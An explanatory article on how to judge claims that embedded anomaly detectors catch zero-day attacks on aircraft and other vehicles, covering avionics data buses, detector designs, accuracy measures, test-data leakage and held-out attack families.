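# Evaluating claims that embedded anomaly detectors catch zero-day attacks on aircraft

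## How an embedded detector works and what its accuracy figure counts

Aircraft, cars and drones run on computers that read sensors, exchange messages over internal wiring and drive control surfaces, wheels or rotors. A cyber-physical attack uses software, networks or sensors to change how such a machine behaves. One defence is an anomaly detector, a program that has a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when observations depart from it. An embedded detector runs on a small computer inside the vehicle. Because an anomaly detector does not need a description of an attack beforehand, it could in principle catch a zero-day attack, which exploits a vulnerability that the maker and defenders do not yet know about.

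*ROBOCOP* (Kaur, Celik and Voyles, 2024) reported 93% detection accuracy against "zero-day attacks" on the F1-tenth, a small autonomous car. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) reported detection rates over 99.45%, and "perfect results" for one component, on a data bus that military aircraft use. A reader can conclude very little from these figures about an aircraft in flight until it is clear what the detector measured and which events the researchers counted.

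### Two data buses without sender checks

A data bus is the wiring over which avionics units exchange messages. The usual standard on civil aircraft is ARINC 429, which dates from 1977. Each bus has one transmitter and up to 20 receivers, so a receiver that has to reply needs a second, separate bus. Each message is 32 bits long, and 19 of those bits carry data. Because a bus has only one transmitter, the message format has no field for the sender's identity, and receivers accept whatever arrives. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (Trask, Movit and colleagues, 2024) counts 19 updates to the standard, none of which added encryption or authentication. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (Wool and Gilboa Markevich, 2020) notes that 19 bits are typically too few for a secure authentication code, and that a new protocol would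 mean modifying thousands of aircraft.

MIL-STD-1553 is the military counterpart, first published in 1973 and still in service on the F-15, F-16 and F-35. One unit, the bus controller, starts every transfer. It commands one of up to 31 remote terminals (such as the radar or the navigation computer) to transmit or receive, and the terminal normally replies with a status word. Every unit on the bus receives all the traffic. Most messages follow a fixed schedule that typically repeats every 40 to 640 milliseconds. A terminal cannot check that a command came from the real controller, so a compromised unit with the controller's capabilities can issue its own commands, as *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017) explains.

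### Where a detector can sit

Messages on a 1553 bus follow a fixed schedule, so a detector can check their order and timing. Stan and colleagues built such a detector using a Markov chain, a table of which message may follow which and how often, filled in from recorded legitimate traffic. Suppose message 4 always follows message 3. If an attacker inserts an unknown message 5 between them, the transition has no entry in the table and the detector flags it. A copy of message 4 would pass the check on order but arrive at the wrong time. The features are the source and destination addresses, the channel, the number of data words, a marker for special commands and the message's time cycle. They do not include the data themselves, so a compromised navigation unit that sent a false position in its proper slot, at the proper length, would leave every feature unchanged.

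A detector on the wires reads voltages. Small manufacturing differences give each transmitter its own electrical signature, even among units of the same model. Wool and Gilboa Markevich sampled the signal on ARINC 429 lines and used these signatures to detect when someone had swapped a transmitter for a rogue one, even while the rogue was still sending normal data. But if an attacker alters the software of a legitimate unit, the hardware and its signature stay the same, so this detector cannot detect the attack. Wool and Gilboa Markevich advise pairing it with one that reads message content. Similarly, Levy and colleagues' system checks the voltages for added devices when the aircraft starts, then monitors both the senders' signatures and the sequence of messages.

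Other detectors run inside an avionics computer and monitor a program's behaviour. In *An Intrusion Detection Process for an Avionic Embedded System* (2018), Damien, Fumey and colleagues proposed monitoring an application's use of processor time, memory and operating-system calls, and comparing each with a limit, such as ten calls per execution cycle. They then implemented the approach in *Anomaly Based Intrusion Detection for an Avionic Embedded System* (2018), using an integrated modular avionics platform, a computer that several aircraft functions share, with a cockpit display running on it.

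Finally, a detector can work on physical quantities such as airspeed, altitude or the commanded position of an elevator. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that most studies take these values as they reach or leave the control system, not at the physical device. If an attacker falsifies a reading before that point, the detector receives only the false value and can catch it only if it is inconsistent with other data, such as another sensor's reading or the aircraft's recent motion.

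Broken equipment can produce the same inconsistency as an attack. In *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 real drone flights, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) distinguish a fault (a defect in some property of the system) from an anomaly (a deviation in behaviour) and a failure (the loss of a function). A stuck altimeter and one under attack may produce the same anomaly. An alarm therefore indicates a departure from normal but not its cause, so the design by Damien and colleagues passes each anomaly to a separate module that tries to confirm an attack before alerting the crew or the ground.

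According to Damien and colleagues, a detector on an aircraft must not disturb the real-time execution of flight functions or consume much of the computer's resources. It must also meet certification requirements and stay effective for at least 20 years. An airline can't update it at every landing, because grounding the aircraft costs too much. These limits affect which detection method engineers choose, and *Implementation of a Host-Based Intrusion Detection System for Avionic Applications* describes choosing one by weighing detection against resource use. On the small car, Kaur and colleagues' detector took about 20 megabytes and added 12% to the computing load.

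Levy and colleagues measured an average of 1.27 milliseconds to judge one message in context on a 2.11 GHz Intel Core i7, a laptop processor. The 1553 bus carries one million bits per second, so a 20-bit word takes 20 microseconds. The longest transfer, between two terminals, has 36 words, so it lasts about 0.72 milliseconds plus short gaps. On a bus with little idle time, that processor would fall behind if it handled messages one at a time, and an avionics computer may well be slower.

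### From observation to alarm

Whatever a detector reads, it goes through much the same steps. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural Network-Enhanced Kalman Filter for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, give a recent version for sensor data. At time t the detector receives an observation, y(t). From earlier observations and the commands sent to the actuators, its model has already computed a prediction, ŷ(t). The difference is the residual:

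r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

The detector turns the residual into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

An aircraft at 10,000 feet is climbing at 20 feet per second. The model predicts an altitude of 10,020 feet one second later, but the altimeter reads 10,026, so the residual is 6 feet. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 4 feet, a suitable score is the squared ratio of the residual to that deviation, (6/4)² = 2.25. With a threshold of 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, the detector raises no alarm. A reading of 10,050 feet would leave a residual of 30 feet and a score of about 56, which would trigger the alarm.

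The prediction may come from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the system's state, predicts the next measurement and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the residual. It needs little computation, which suits small hardware, but it depends on a correct description of how the system moves. Ma and colleagues replace parts of that description with neural networks that learn from data. A detector with several measurements has to merge their residuals into one score. The survey *Security Control of Cyber–Physical Systems under Cyber Attacks* describes the chi-square detector as a common choice. This detector squares each difference between observed and expected value, divides by the expected value, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

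Luo and colleagues distinguish this prediction error from two other scores. One is a predicted label, such as "attack", which the model outputs directly. The other is reconstruction error, which measures how much an autoencoder's output differs from its input. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. It learns to restore normal data well and tends to do worse on anything else.

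The message detector of Levy and colleagues passes four consecutive messages, each described by eight features, through an autoencoder. The score is the reconstruction error, measured as the mean squared error between the original and restored sequences. They set the threshold at the largest error the trained network produced on normal traffic set aside for this purpose. That traffic therefore produces no false alarms, but a normal message of a kind missing from it, such as one from a rare phase of flight, may still exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold would prevent such false alarms but cause the detector to miss more attacks.

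A detector can wait for high scores to accumulate before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but adds some delay. Wool and Gilboa Markevich added a "suspicion counter" that goes up with every word the detector flags and down with every word it passes, and triggers the alarm only when the count is high enough. With the counter, they reported near-zero false alarms per second and detection of a rogue transmitter in under 50 milliseconds.

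### Learning from normal data or from labelled attacks

A detector can learn from normal data only, or from labelled examples of both normal behaviour and attacks. The second kind is a classifier, and its training is supervised. Kaur and colleagues use a classifier as the first stage of their car system. They train it on program files labelled as benign or as belonging to a class of attack, then test it on a class they left out.

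Detectors on aircraft often have to be trained on normal data alone. Wool and Gilboa Markevich point out that a defender of an ARINC 429 line can record the legitimate transmitter but has no samples of the device an attacker will bring. *Attack Injection into Avionic Systems through Application Code Mutation* reports finding no public attack data for aircraft applications, so it presents a tool that generates some by altering program code.

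Training a detector only on normal data is attractive for catching zero-day attacks because the model does not depend on a list of known attacks. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that anomaly detection finds previously unseen attacks better than other methods do, but that an accurate model of normal behaviour is hard to develop. For example, Trask and colleagues found that the ground-proximity warning unit in their simulator sent more messages than the standard assigned to it. A detector that defined normal behaviour from the standard alone could have raised false alarms.

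The labels "supervised" and "unsupervised" don't reliably show whether attacks were used to build a detector. Stan and colleagues call their Markov-chain detector supervised, though its training set holds only legitimate messages, and Levy and colleagues describe a later version of that work as unsupervised. It is safer to look at what went into both training and tuning. In the process that Damien and colleagues propose, engineers first model normal behaviour without attacks, then inject attacks in the laboratory and revise the limits if the detector misses some, so the finished detector is partly shaped by attacks.

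For this reason researchers use separate data to fit the model (training data), to settle the remaining choices, such as the size of a network or the threshold (validation data), and to score the finished detector (test data). If they adjust the threshold after seeing the test result, the test data have become validation data, and the score is likely to overstate the detector's performance. For their voltage classifiers, Levy and colleagues split the recordings chronologically into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Kaur and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which usually means dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. They also used a validation set to choose the model's settings.

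Validation data need not contain attacks. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), a simulation study from another industry, sets its threshold using only held-out data from normal operation. This keeps attack data out of the tuning but does not ensure that the detector will catch any attacks. More broadly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a paper that Aviation Today (2021) reported on, said the main challenge was guaranteeing that training on sampled data carries over to unseen operational data.

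### What the percentage counts

On a test set, every sample is either an attack or normal, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. A confusion table counts the four combinations. Here is an invented example with 1,000 samples, 100 of them attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Normal | 18 false positives (FP) | 882 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

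The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all samples judged correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 97.2% |
| Detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate: share of attacks that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False-positive rate: share of normal samples that raise an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% |
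| Precision: share of alarms that real attacks cause | TP / (TP + FP) | 83.3% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 86.5% |

Accuracy is the highest figure because most of the correct classifications are true negatives, the 882 normal samples that raised no alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm would catch no attacks but still score 90% accuracy on this test set. Luo and colleagues therefore prefer precision, recall and F1 when the classes are unequal in size. F1 ignores true negatives, so they cannot inflate it. Precision and F1 still depend on the share of samples that are attacks, which is one in ten in this test set and far lower in flight.

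Detectors that would perform very differently on board can have the same accuracy. A detector with 93% accuracy on these 1,000 samples made 70 mistakes. If all 70 were missed attacks, its detection rate is 30% and it raised no false alarms. If all 70 were false alarms, it caught every attack, with a false-positive rate of 7.8% and a precision of 59%.

Authors do not always distinguish detection rate from accuracy. Levy and colleagues call the 99.45% a detection rate in their abstract but the classification accuracy of the voltage classifiers in the body of the paper. Their "perfect" result is better defined, as precision and recall of 1, which means the message detector missed no attack messages and raised no false alarms on those test sets.

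Each number in the tables belongs to one threshold. To compare detectors across thresholds, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it, the AUC:

AUC = P(attack score > normal score) + ½ P(the two are equal)

AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn attack sample scores higher than a randomly drawn normal sample. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. If 5% of normal samples, perhaps those recorded in turbulence, score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.95. Yet the detector catches no attacks at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 5%.

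An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as one "sample". Kaur and colleagues' classifier judges a program file, and Levy and colleagues' message detector judges a message together with the three before it. Wool and Gilboa Markevich's detector judges a single 32-bit word, until its suspicion counter turns words into alarms. An attack that sends 200 false messages can count as 200 true positives or as one, depending on the unit. A detector that flags only the last of the 200 has a detection rate of 0.5% by message and 100% by attack, though the attack may already have done its damage by then.

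## Checking what "zero-day" meant in the test

Researchers rarely have a real zero-day attack to test a detector on, so they usually substitute an unseen attack, meaning one that was absent from the data they used to build and tune the detector. The vulnerability behind an unseen attack may have been public for years. Anyone judging a figure for "zero-day detection" therefore has to find out which attacks the researchers called zero-day, and why.

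### New vulnerability or new behaviour

*Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviews 20 years of documented incidents to see what was new about them. It combines 42 incidents from public sources with 380 records from Google Project Zero, a team that tracks exploits used in real attacks, and 892 from Zero-day.cz, a security company's catalogue. Removing duplicates leaves 937 records. About 71% involve memory corruption, where an attacker makes a program alter its memory in ways its programmers did not intend. Another 19% involve flaws in logic or design.

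Under this definition, a vulnerability is a zero-day only if there is evidence that someone exploited it before the vendor or the public knew of it. Once inside, the attackers mostly did familiar things. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, gave attackers a new way to run their own code on other people's servers, a goal they had long pursued by other routes.

Jibunoh and colleagues argue from this that tests built on new behaviour may overstate zero-day detection, because many machine-learning detectors search for unusual activity and a real zero-day attack can look statistically normal. They add that the Log4Shell flaw was in affected systems for more than eight years without any report of a machine-learning detector noticing it. That example is weaker than it seems, because detectors monitor activity and a flaw produces no activity to detect until someone exploits it. Jibunoh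 and colleagues also ran no detectors on the incidents. Their paper gives a good reason to distrust zero-day figures but doesn't estimate how inaccurate they are.

If most zero-day attacks continue with familiar steps, as their finding suggests, a detector that recognises those steps can catch some of them without knowing the vulnerability. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, measured this with Snort, a program that compares network traffic with signatures of known attacks. He tested Snort with an old set of rules against 356 attacks, 183 of which were unknown to those rules. Snort detected 17% of the unknown attacks, against 54% of those that the rules should in theory have covered. After examining how prone the matching signatures were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, he gave 8.2% as a conservative estimate of Snort's zero-day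 detection rate. So even a tool with no model of normal behaviour can detect some zero-day attacks.

*Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a zero-day threat by behaviour, as a tactic or technique that threat researchers have not met before. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a "Zero-day Detection Rate", which is the detection rate on a class of attack left out of training. The word also appears in bug reporting. *An Empirical Analysis of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Disclosed by the Zero Day Initiative* (Shet and Alsmadi, 2025) analyses 415 vulnerabilities from a programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws to vendors, and a flaw on that list may never have been used in an attack.

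The two main definitions disagree about half of the possible cases:

| | Familiar behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | Not a zero-day | Zero-day for Redino and colleagues only |
| Unknown vulnerability | Zero-day for Jibunoh and colleagues only | Zero-day for both |

An attacker who injects false messages, however unusual, on an aircraft's ARINC 429 or MIL-STD-1553 data bus exploits the long-known lack of sender checks. The attacker may have used a zero-day vulnerability to get into a connected unit, but an experiment that starts with the attacker already on the bus leaves that step out.

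### Detecting the effect whatever the flaw

Someone defending an embedded detector can reply that the vulnerability doesn't matter. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) separates methods that work on information technology from those that use the laws of physics, and notes that even if an attack is complicated in computing terms, the physical process must still obey those laws. Some physics-based detectors check invariants, which *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes as models of the physical state in which certain physical laws must hold.

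If an attacker freezes the altitude reading of an aircraft climbing at 600 feet per minute, the reading no longer agrees with the vertical speed. The residual is the same whether the attacker got in through an unknown memory flaw in the navigation computer or with a stolen maintenance password. Researchers who show that their detector catches the frozen reading after a break-in with the password can therefore expect it to catch the same frozen reading after a break-in through the memory flaw.

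This reply is sound, but it makes the word "zero-day" redundant. The test shows that the detector catches a frozen altitude reading during a climb. It gives no evidence that the detector would catch an altitude reading that drifts by a few feet per minute, or a false elevator command, whether or not the attack exploits a new flaw.

Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) make the narrower kind of claim in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*. Their detector caught 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. Readers can see which effects they tested. The detector would probably catch an exploit that produced one of those six effects, but the paper gives no detection rate for any other effect. Some exploits, such as one that copies data or waits for a later flight, have no physical effect to detect.

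The records that Jibunoh and colleagues collected can't show how often exploits on aircraft would have a visible physical effect. Project Zero and Zero-day.cz list only software vulnerabilities, mostly in enterprise software and security systems. Of the 42 incidents the researchers gathered themselves, about 17% involved hardware. Avionics computers also run software that may have memory flaws, but the 71% figure describes flaws that people found and exploited in office and server products.

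### From weak stand-ins to strong ones

Researchers use several substitutes for a zero-day attack, which differ in how much about the attack is new to the detector. From weakest to strongest:

| Stand-in | What is new to the detector | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out samples | Individual messages or records | The attack, the tool, the recording session and the network |
| Altered copies of known attacks | Some of the values | The method of attack and most of its pattern |
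| A held-out attack family | The method of attack | The network, the normal data and the people who made the attacks |
| Attacks that an independent team makes after the detector is frozen | The method, the tools and the choice of target | The system under attack |

Suppose researchers randomly select 7,000 of the 10,000 false messages in one attack to train a detector, then test it on the other 3,000. The detector has never processed those 3,000 messages, but it has processed thousands from the same attack, seconds apart. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares random splitting with a split that keeps each recording wholly in training or wholly in testing. For one set of features, the detection rate was 93.65% with the random split and 79.65% with separate recordings. Separate recordings can still contain the same kinds of attack.

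*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) uses NSL-KDD, an old network dataset whose official test set includes attack types missing from its training set. Accuracy was 19 to 23 percentage points lower on these new types than on the familiar ones.

Altered copies come from changing the numbers that describe a known attack, blending two attacks, or sampling from a generative model trained on known attacks. A copy normally stays close to its original, so a detector that recognises the original is likely to recognise the copy, even though its exact values are new.

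An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, such as message flooding or sensor spoofing. In a leave-one-family-out test, researchers remove one family from the training data, train the detector on the rest and score it on the missing family. They repeat this for each family. Testing by an independent team is stricter, because the detector's developers don't choose the attacks and no one can adjust the detector after seeing them.

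### Finding out which one a paper used

The description of the data split usually shows what "zero-day" meant. "Random", "stratified" and "ten-fold cross-validation" normally mean random held-out samples, unless the paper also states that an attack class was removed. "Perturbed", "mutated", "synthetic" and "generated" suggest altered copies. The signs of a held-out family are terms such as "leave-one-out", "zero-shot" or "excluded from training", and a separate result for each missing family. That design needs a new training run for every family, so a study that trained one model and reports one table for all attacks probably didn't use it.

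The test also depends on which attacks stayed in the training data. A researcher who holds out "false altitude" but trains on "false airspeed" may have withheld very little that is new to the detector, if the same tool created both by adding a constant to a reading. Redino and colleagues address this explicitly. They held out attack types that differ in tactic and technique from the ones in training, and separately checked that their system did not label a new variety of a known type as novel.

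An attack kept out of the training data is no longer unseen if researchers used it to tune the detector. Besides using it to set the threshold, they may try 30 features and keep the 10 that best separate the attacks from normal data, or train for many rounds and keep the version that catches the most attacks.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited the released code of nine published detectors that monitor how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. Four of them used the labels of the test attacks to choose a model or set a threshold. Two picked among saved versions of the model by their test scores, one accepted or rejected models by their precision and recall on the test set, and one set its threshold from the test results. When Moon and colleagues chose among the same saved versions without the test labels, a precision score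 that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33 in four configurations.

Even a careful reading of the paper may not reveal the problem. The paper on MAGIC, one of the four detectors, describes a threshold based on false positives in normal data, but Moon and colleagues found that the released code instead sets the threshold to reach a target detection rate on the test attacks. When a paper comes with code, it is worth finding the lines that set the threshold.

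Using attacks for tuning is legitimate if they differ from those in the final test. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) used attacks from an earlier period to choose the model version, set the threshold from normal data alone and kept the last period for testing. They did not use attacks for tuning on the ATLASv2 dataset, because its attacks fall in a single period and share so much malicious code that tuning on one would have revealed too much about those in the test. For a zero-day claim, tuning and test attacks should belong to different families.

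Some contact between test data and design is harmless, and a good paper reports how much there was. Before splitting the data, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed records that appeared under two conflicting labels. This step used labels from the whole dataset, including what became the test set, but removed only 28 of about two million records.

### What happens when a family is missing

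The gas-pipeline study *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of how much the choice of stand-in for a zero-day attack matters. Published detectors for industrial control systems had reported detection rates above 99%, typically after training on the same types of attack used in the test. The study used three of these detectors and data from a laboratory pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 network packets in the data belong to attacks, which cover 35 types in seven categories.

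The researchers removed every example of one attack type from training, then measured how much of it the detectors still caught. They did this for each attack type and for whole categories. Detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% on some unseen types. One detector, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 97.8% of the commands that changed operating parameters when it had trained on such commands and 2.2% when it had not.

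Detection rates hardly fell for one category, attacks with malicious function codes, which are the numbers that tell a device which operation to perform. Two of the three detectors still caught 100% and 99.9% of these attacks. The malicious codes never occur in normal operation, so almost any check on them would work. When attackers injected false pressure readings, the detectors caught values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹ without having trained on them, but largely missed an attack that sent values like 7.52, inside the pipeline's normal range. An attacker who wants to mislead a pilot would also choose believable values.

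Two years later, *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reported similar results. Detection rose linearly with the number of attack examples in training, which suggests that the classifiers were memorising particular attacks. The exception was again an attack with an otherwise unused function code.

Zaro has since run a more controlled version on office-network traffic, using a corrected release of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Each sample is a flow, a summary of one connection's duration, packet sizes and timing. Zaro tested a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and two neural networks, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer. For every detector, he set the threshold at the score that 1% of normal validation flows exceed, so the false-positive rate should be about 1%. He repeated everything with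 five random seeds, which changed the sampled data and the models' starting state.

On flows from familiar families, all four detectors caught between 99.9% and 100%. With the family missing from training, the averages were:

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
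| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The botnet and web rows are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families. Even for larger families, the result could depend on which flows were in the training sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and about 25% with the other three. A paper that reports one training run could have gotten either result.

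Zaro originally planned to use altered copies as the zero-day test, with the held-out families only as a check that the copies behaved like new attacks, but the copies were easier to detect. He altered the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence, and allowed a typical value to roughly double at most. Under the most damaging alterations he found within that limit, the two tree-based detectors still caught 99.7% of the attacks, the FT-Transformer 94.6% and the 1D-CNN 90.9%. Using these copies as the zero-day test would have overstated detection of new families by 24 to 72 percentage points. It would also have hidden the difference between the random forest and XGBoost, which did equally well on the copies but had detection rates of 76.2% and 40.2% on the held-out families.

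A weak search could have missed damaging alterations, so for the tree-based detectors Zaro also used an exact method that either finds an alteration that evades the detector or proves that none exists within the limit. It proved that at least 99.8% of a sample of flows had no such alteration. Many altered flows also could not occur on a network, because their bytes per second no longer matched their bytes and duration. Zaro recalculated such values, reran most of the attacks and found nearly the same gap.

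The main experiment split flows at random, so he also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. Detection of familiar attacks stayed between 96.2% and 99.8%. Mean detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the corresponding means were 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%. The gap between familiar and unseen families persists, but its size depends heavily on the detector and the data.

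All of these detectors had trained on labelled attacks. Zaro also tested two that trained only on normal data, again with a 1% false-positive target. An isolation forest, which scores a sample by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows across the six families, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Normal office traffic includes many odd but harmless connections, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than about 99% of normal traffic.

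Other detectors trained only on normal traffic have done far better. An autoencoder that Redino and colleagues trained on normal traffic from a cyber-defence competition separated attacks from normal flows without error. Sarhan and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder that reached 75% to 98% on the original CIC-IDS2017 data, but they note that its false alarms were not measured. These studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Zaro's low figures may not carry over to a 1553 bus, where traffic is much more regular than in an office and an attack has less irregular traffic to blend into. But they do show that training on normal data alone doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch new attacks.

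### Why there is no single zero-day detection rate

In each column of Zaro's table, the mean gives six very different rates equal weight. Other weights would give another mean. In general, if family *i* makes up a share wᵢ of the attacks and the detector catches a fraction dᵢ of that family, the overall detection rate is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Here is an invented detector facing two different mixes of the same three families:

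| Family | Detection rate | Share in mix A | Contribution | Share in mix B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | 0.99 | 80% | 0.792 | 10% | 0.099 |
| False commands | 0.95 | 15% | 0.143 | 20% | 0.190 |
| Slow sensor drift | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 | 70% | 0.070 |
| Overall | | | **94%** | | **36%** |

The detector was the same in both results, and other mixes of attacks could give it any score from 10% to 99%. Test sets tend to contain more of the attacks that are easy to produce in bulk, and flooding produces an enormous number of messages. In flight, the shares depend on what attackers choose, and an attacker who knows which family the detector is weak against can use only that family. For zero-day attacks, the detection rates are also unknown, because some of the families may not exist yet.

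The weighting changes real results a lot. When Zaro weighted the families by their number of test flows instead of equally, XGBoost's mean rose from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the two denial-of-service families are large and XGBoost catches both. The FT-Transformer's mean depends even more on one family, distributed denial of service. Without that family, its mean over the other five would be about 7%.

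A high overall detection rate can also hide poor detection of one type of attack. *Jev-IDS* (2026) reports that its detector, when given a few labelled examples of other attacks, caught 72% to 75% of novel attacks, but only 15% to 26% of those in which an outsider gains access to a machine. In one setting of the same test, a random forest caught every novel attack, but only about 60% of its alarms were correct.

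Missed attacks are even harder to see in measures that include normal samples. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) held out two attack families, totalling 159 flows, and none of its models detected any of those flows. The F1 score, averaged over the normal and attack classes in proportion to their size, still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were normal. When Sarhan and colleagues held out a family called Fuzzers, which sends random input to a program, their random forest detected only 14.8% of it but had an accuracy of 96.9%.

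A paper can usefully report one detection rate for each held-out attack family, all at the same stated false-positive rate. If it adds an average, it should give the weights.

### Which families carry over

Sarhan and colleagues tried to find out why some attack families are easy to detect even when they are left out of training. They used UNSW-NB15, a dataset from a simulated network with nine classes of attack, and left out each class in turn. Their two detectors, a random forest and a simple neural network, caught nearly all of the unseen backdoors and worms but only 15% and 20% of the unseen Fuzzers.

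To explain the difference, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the training and test data for each feature, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Averaged over all features, the distance was around 0.2 for six of the nine classes, and the detectors generally did well on those. For Fuzzers it was 0.5. Detectors plausibly catch what resembles their training data, but this distance is only a rough guide to what they will catch. Exploits also had a distance of 0.5, yet the detectors caught at least 90% of it. Generic had the largest distance, 1.0, and the neural network detected 96% of it while the random forest detected 59%. This may be partly because the test data contained every class, so leaving a large class out of training would shift the distributions more than leaving out a small one that was just as unusual.

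Sarhan and colleagues repeated the test on the same recorded traffic with a different set of features. The random forest's detection of unseen Fuzzers rose from 15% to 51%, while its detection of unseen Exploits fell from 94% to 59%. Whether a detector catches an unseen attack family therefore depends on the combination of attack, features and detector.

Kus and colleagues also trained on one category of attack at a time. After training only on simple false sensor readings, the random forest caught 55.0% of the more complex false readings. When it was trained on every category except the complex readings, it caught 55.8%, so the five additional categories added less than one percentage point. Detection of the complex readings came almost entirely from training on the most similar category, the simple false readings.

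Training on one attack family can help a detector catch another without the reverse being true. In Zaro's experiment, both neural networks caught all of the distributed denial-of-service flows after training on ordinary denial of service, but only about 4% of the ordinary flows after training on the distributed kind. Readers can therefore learn little from a good result on one held-out family without knowing which similar families remained in training. Kus and colleagues found that the similarities their detectors relied on often did not match the categories people had drawn up, so family names are an unreliable guide to which families are similar.

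Holding out a family of attacks also leaves much of the test the same as the training. Zaro deliberately kept the network and the feature extraction method the same to isolate the effect of a new kind of attack. In an avionics laboratory, the same rig would produce the normal data and every family of attack, and the same people would usually write all the attacks, knowing what the detector measures. They can hold out only families they have already thought of. A low detection rate in such a test is therefore strong evidence against a zero-day claim, since the detector failed under favourable conditions. A high rate is weaker evidence for the claim, because a real attacker would bring different tools and could use an attack the testers had not thought of.

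## Checking how the dataset was built

Even on a held-out attack family, a detector can do well by recognising the day of the recording or the laptop that sent the false messages, rather than the attack itself. To rule this out, a reader has to check where the normal samples came from, who made the attacks and how, how the samples were labelled, and how the researchers divided them between training and test.

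### Three industrial datasets

Public attack data for aircraft are scarce, so researchers often test detectors of physical anomalies on data from industrial plants. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution) come from iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks at a six-stage treatment plant, according to *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). WADI covers 14 normal days and two days with attacks on a three-stage distribution network. HAI comes from a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, where real controllers operate a partly simulated plant that generates power from steam and stored water. The shares of anomalous data below come from *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* by Woo,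 Kim and colleagues (2026).

| Dataset | Plant | Attacks | Anomalous share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 36 | 12.14% |
| WADI | Water distribution | 14 or 15 | 5.78% |
| HAI | Power generation | 50 | 4.00% |

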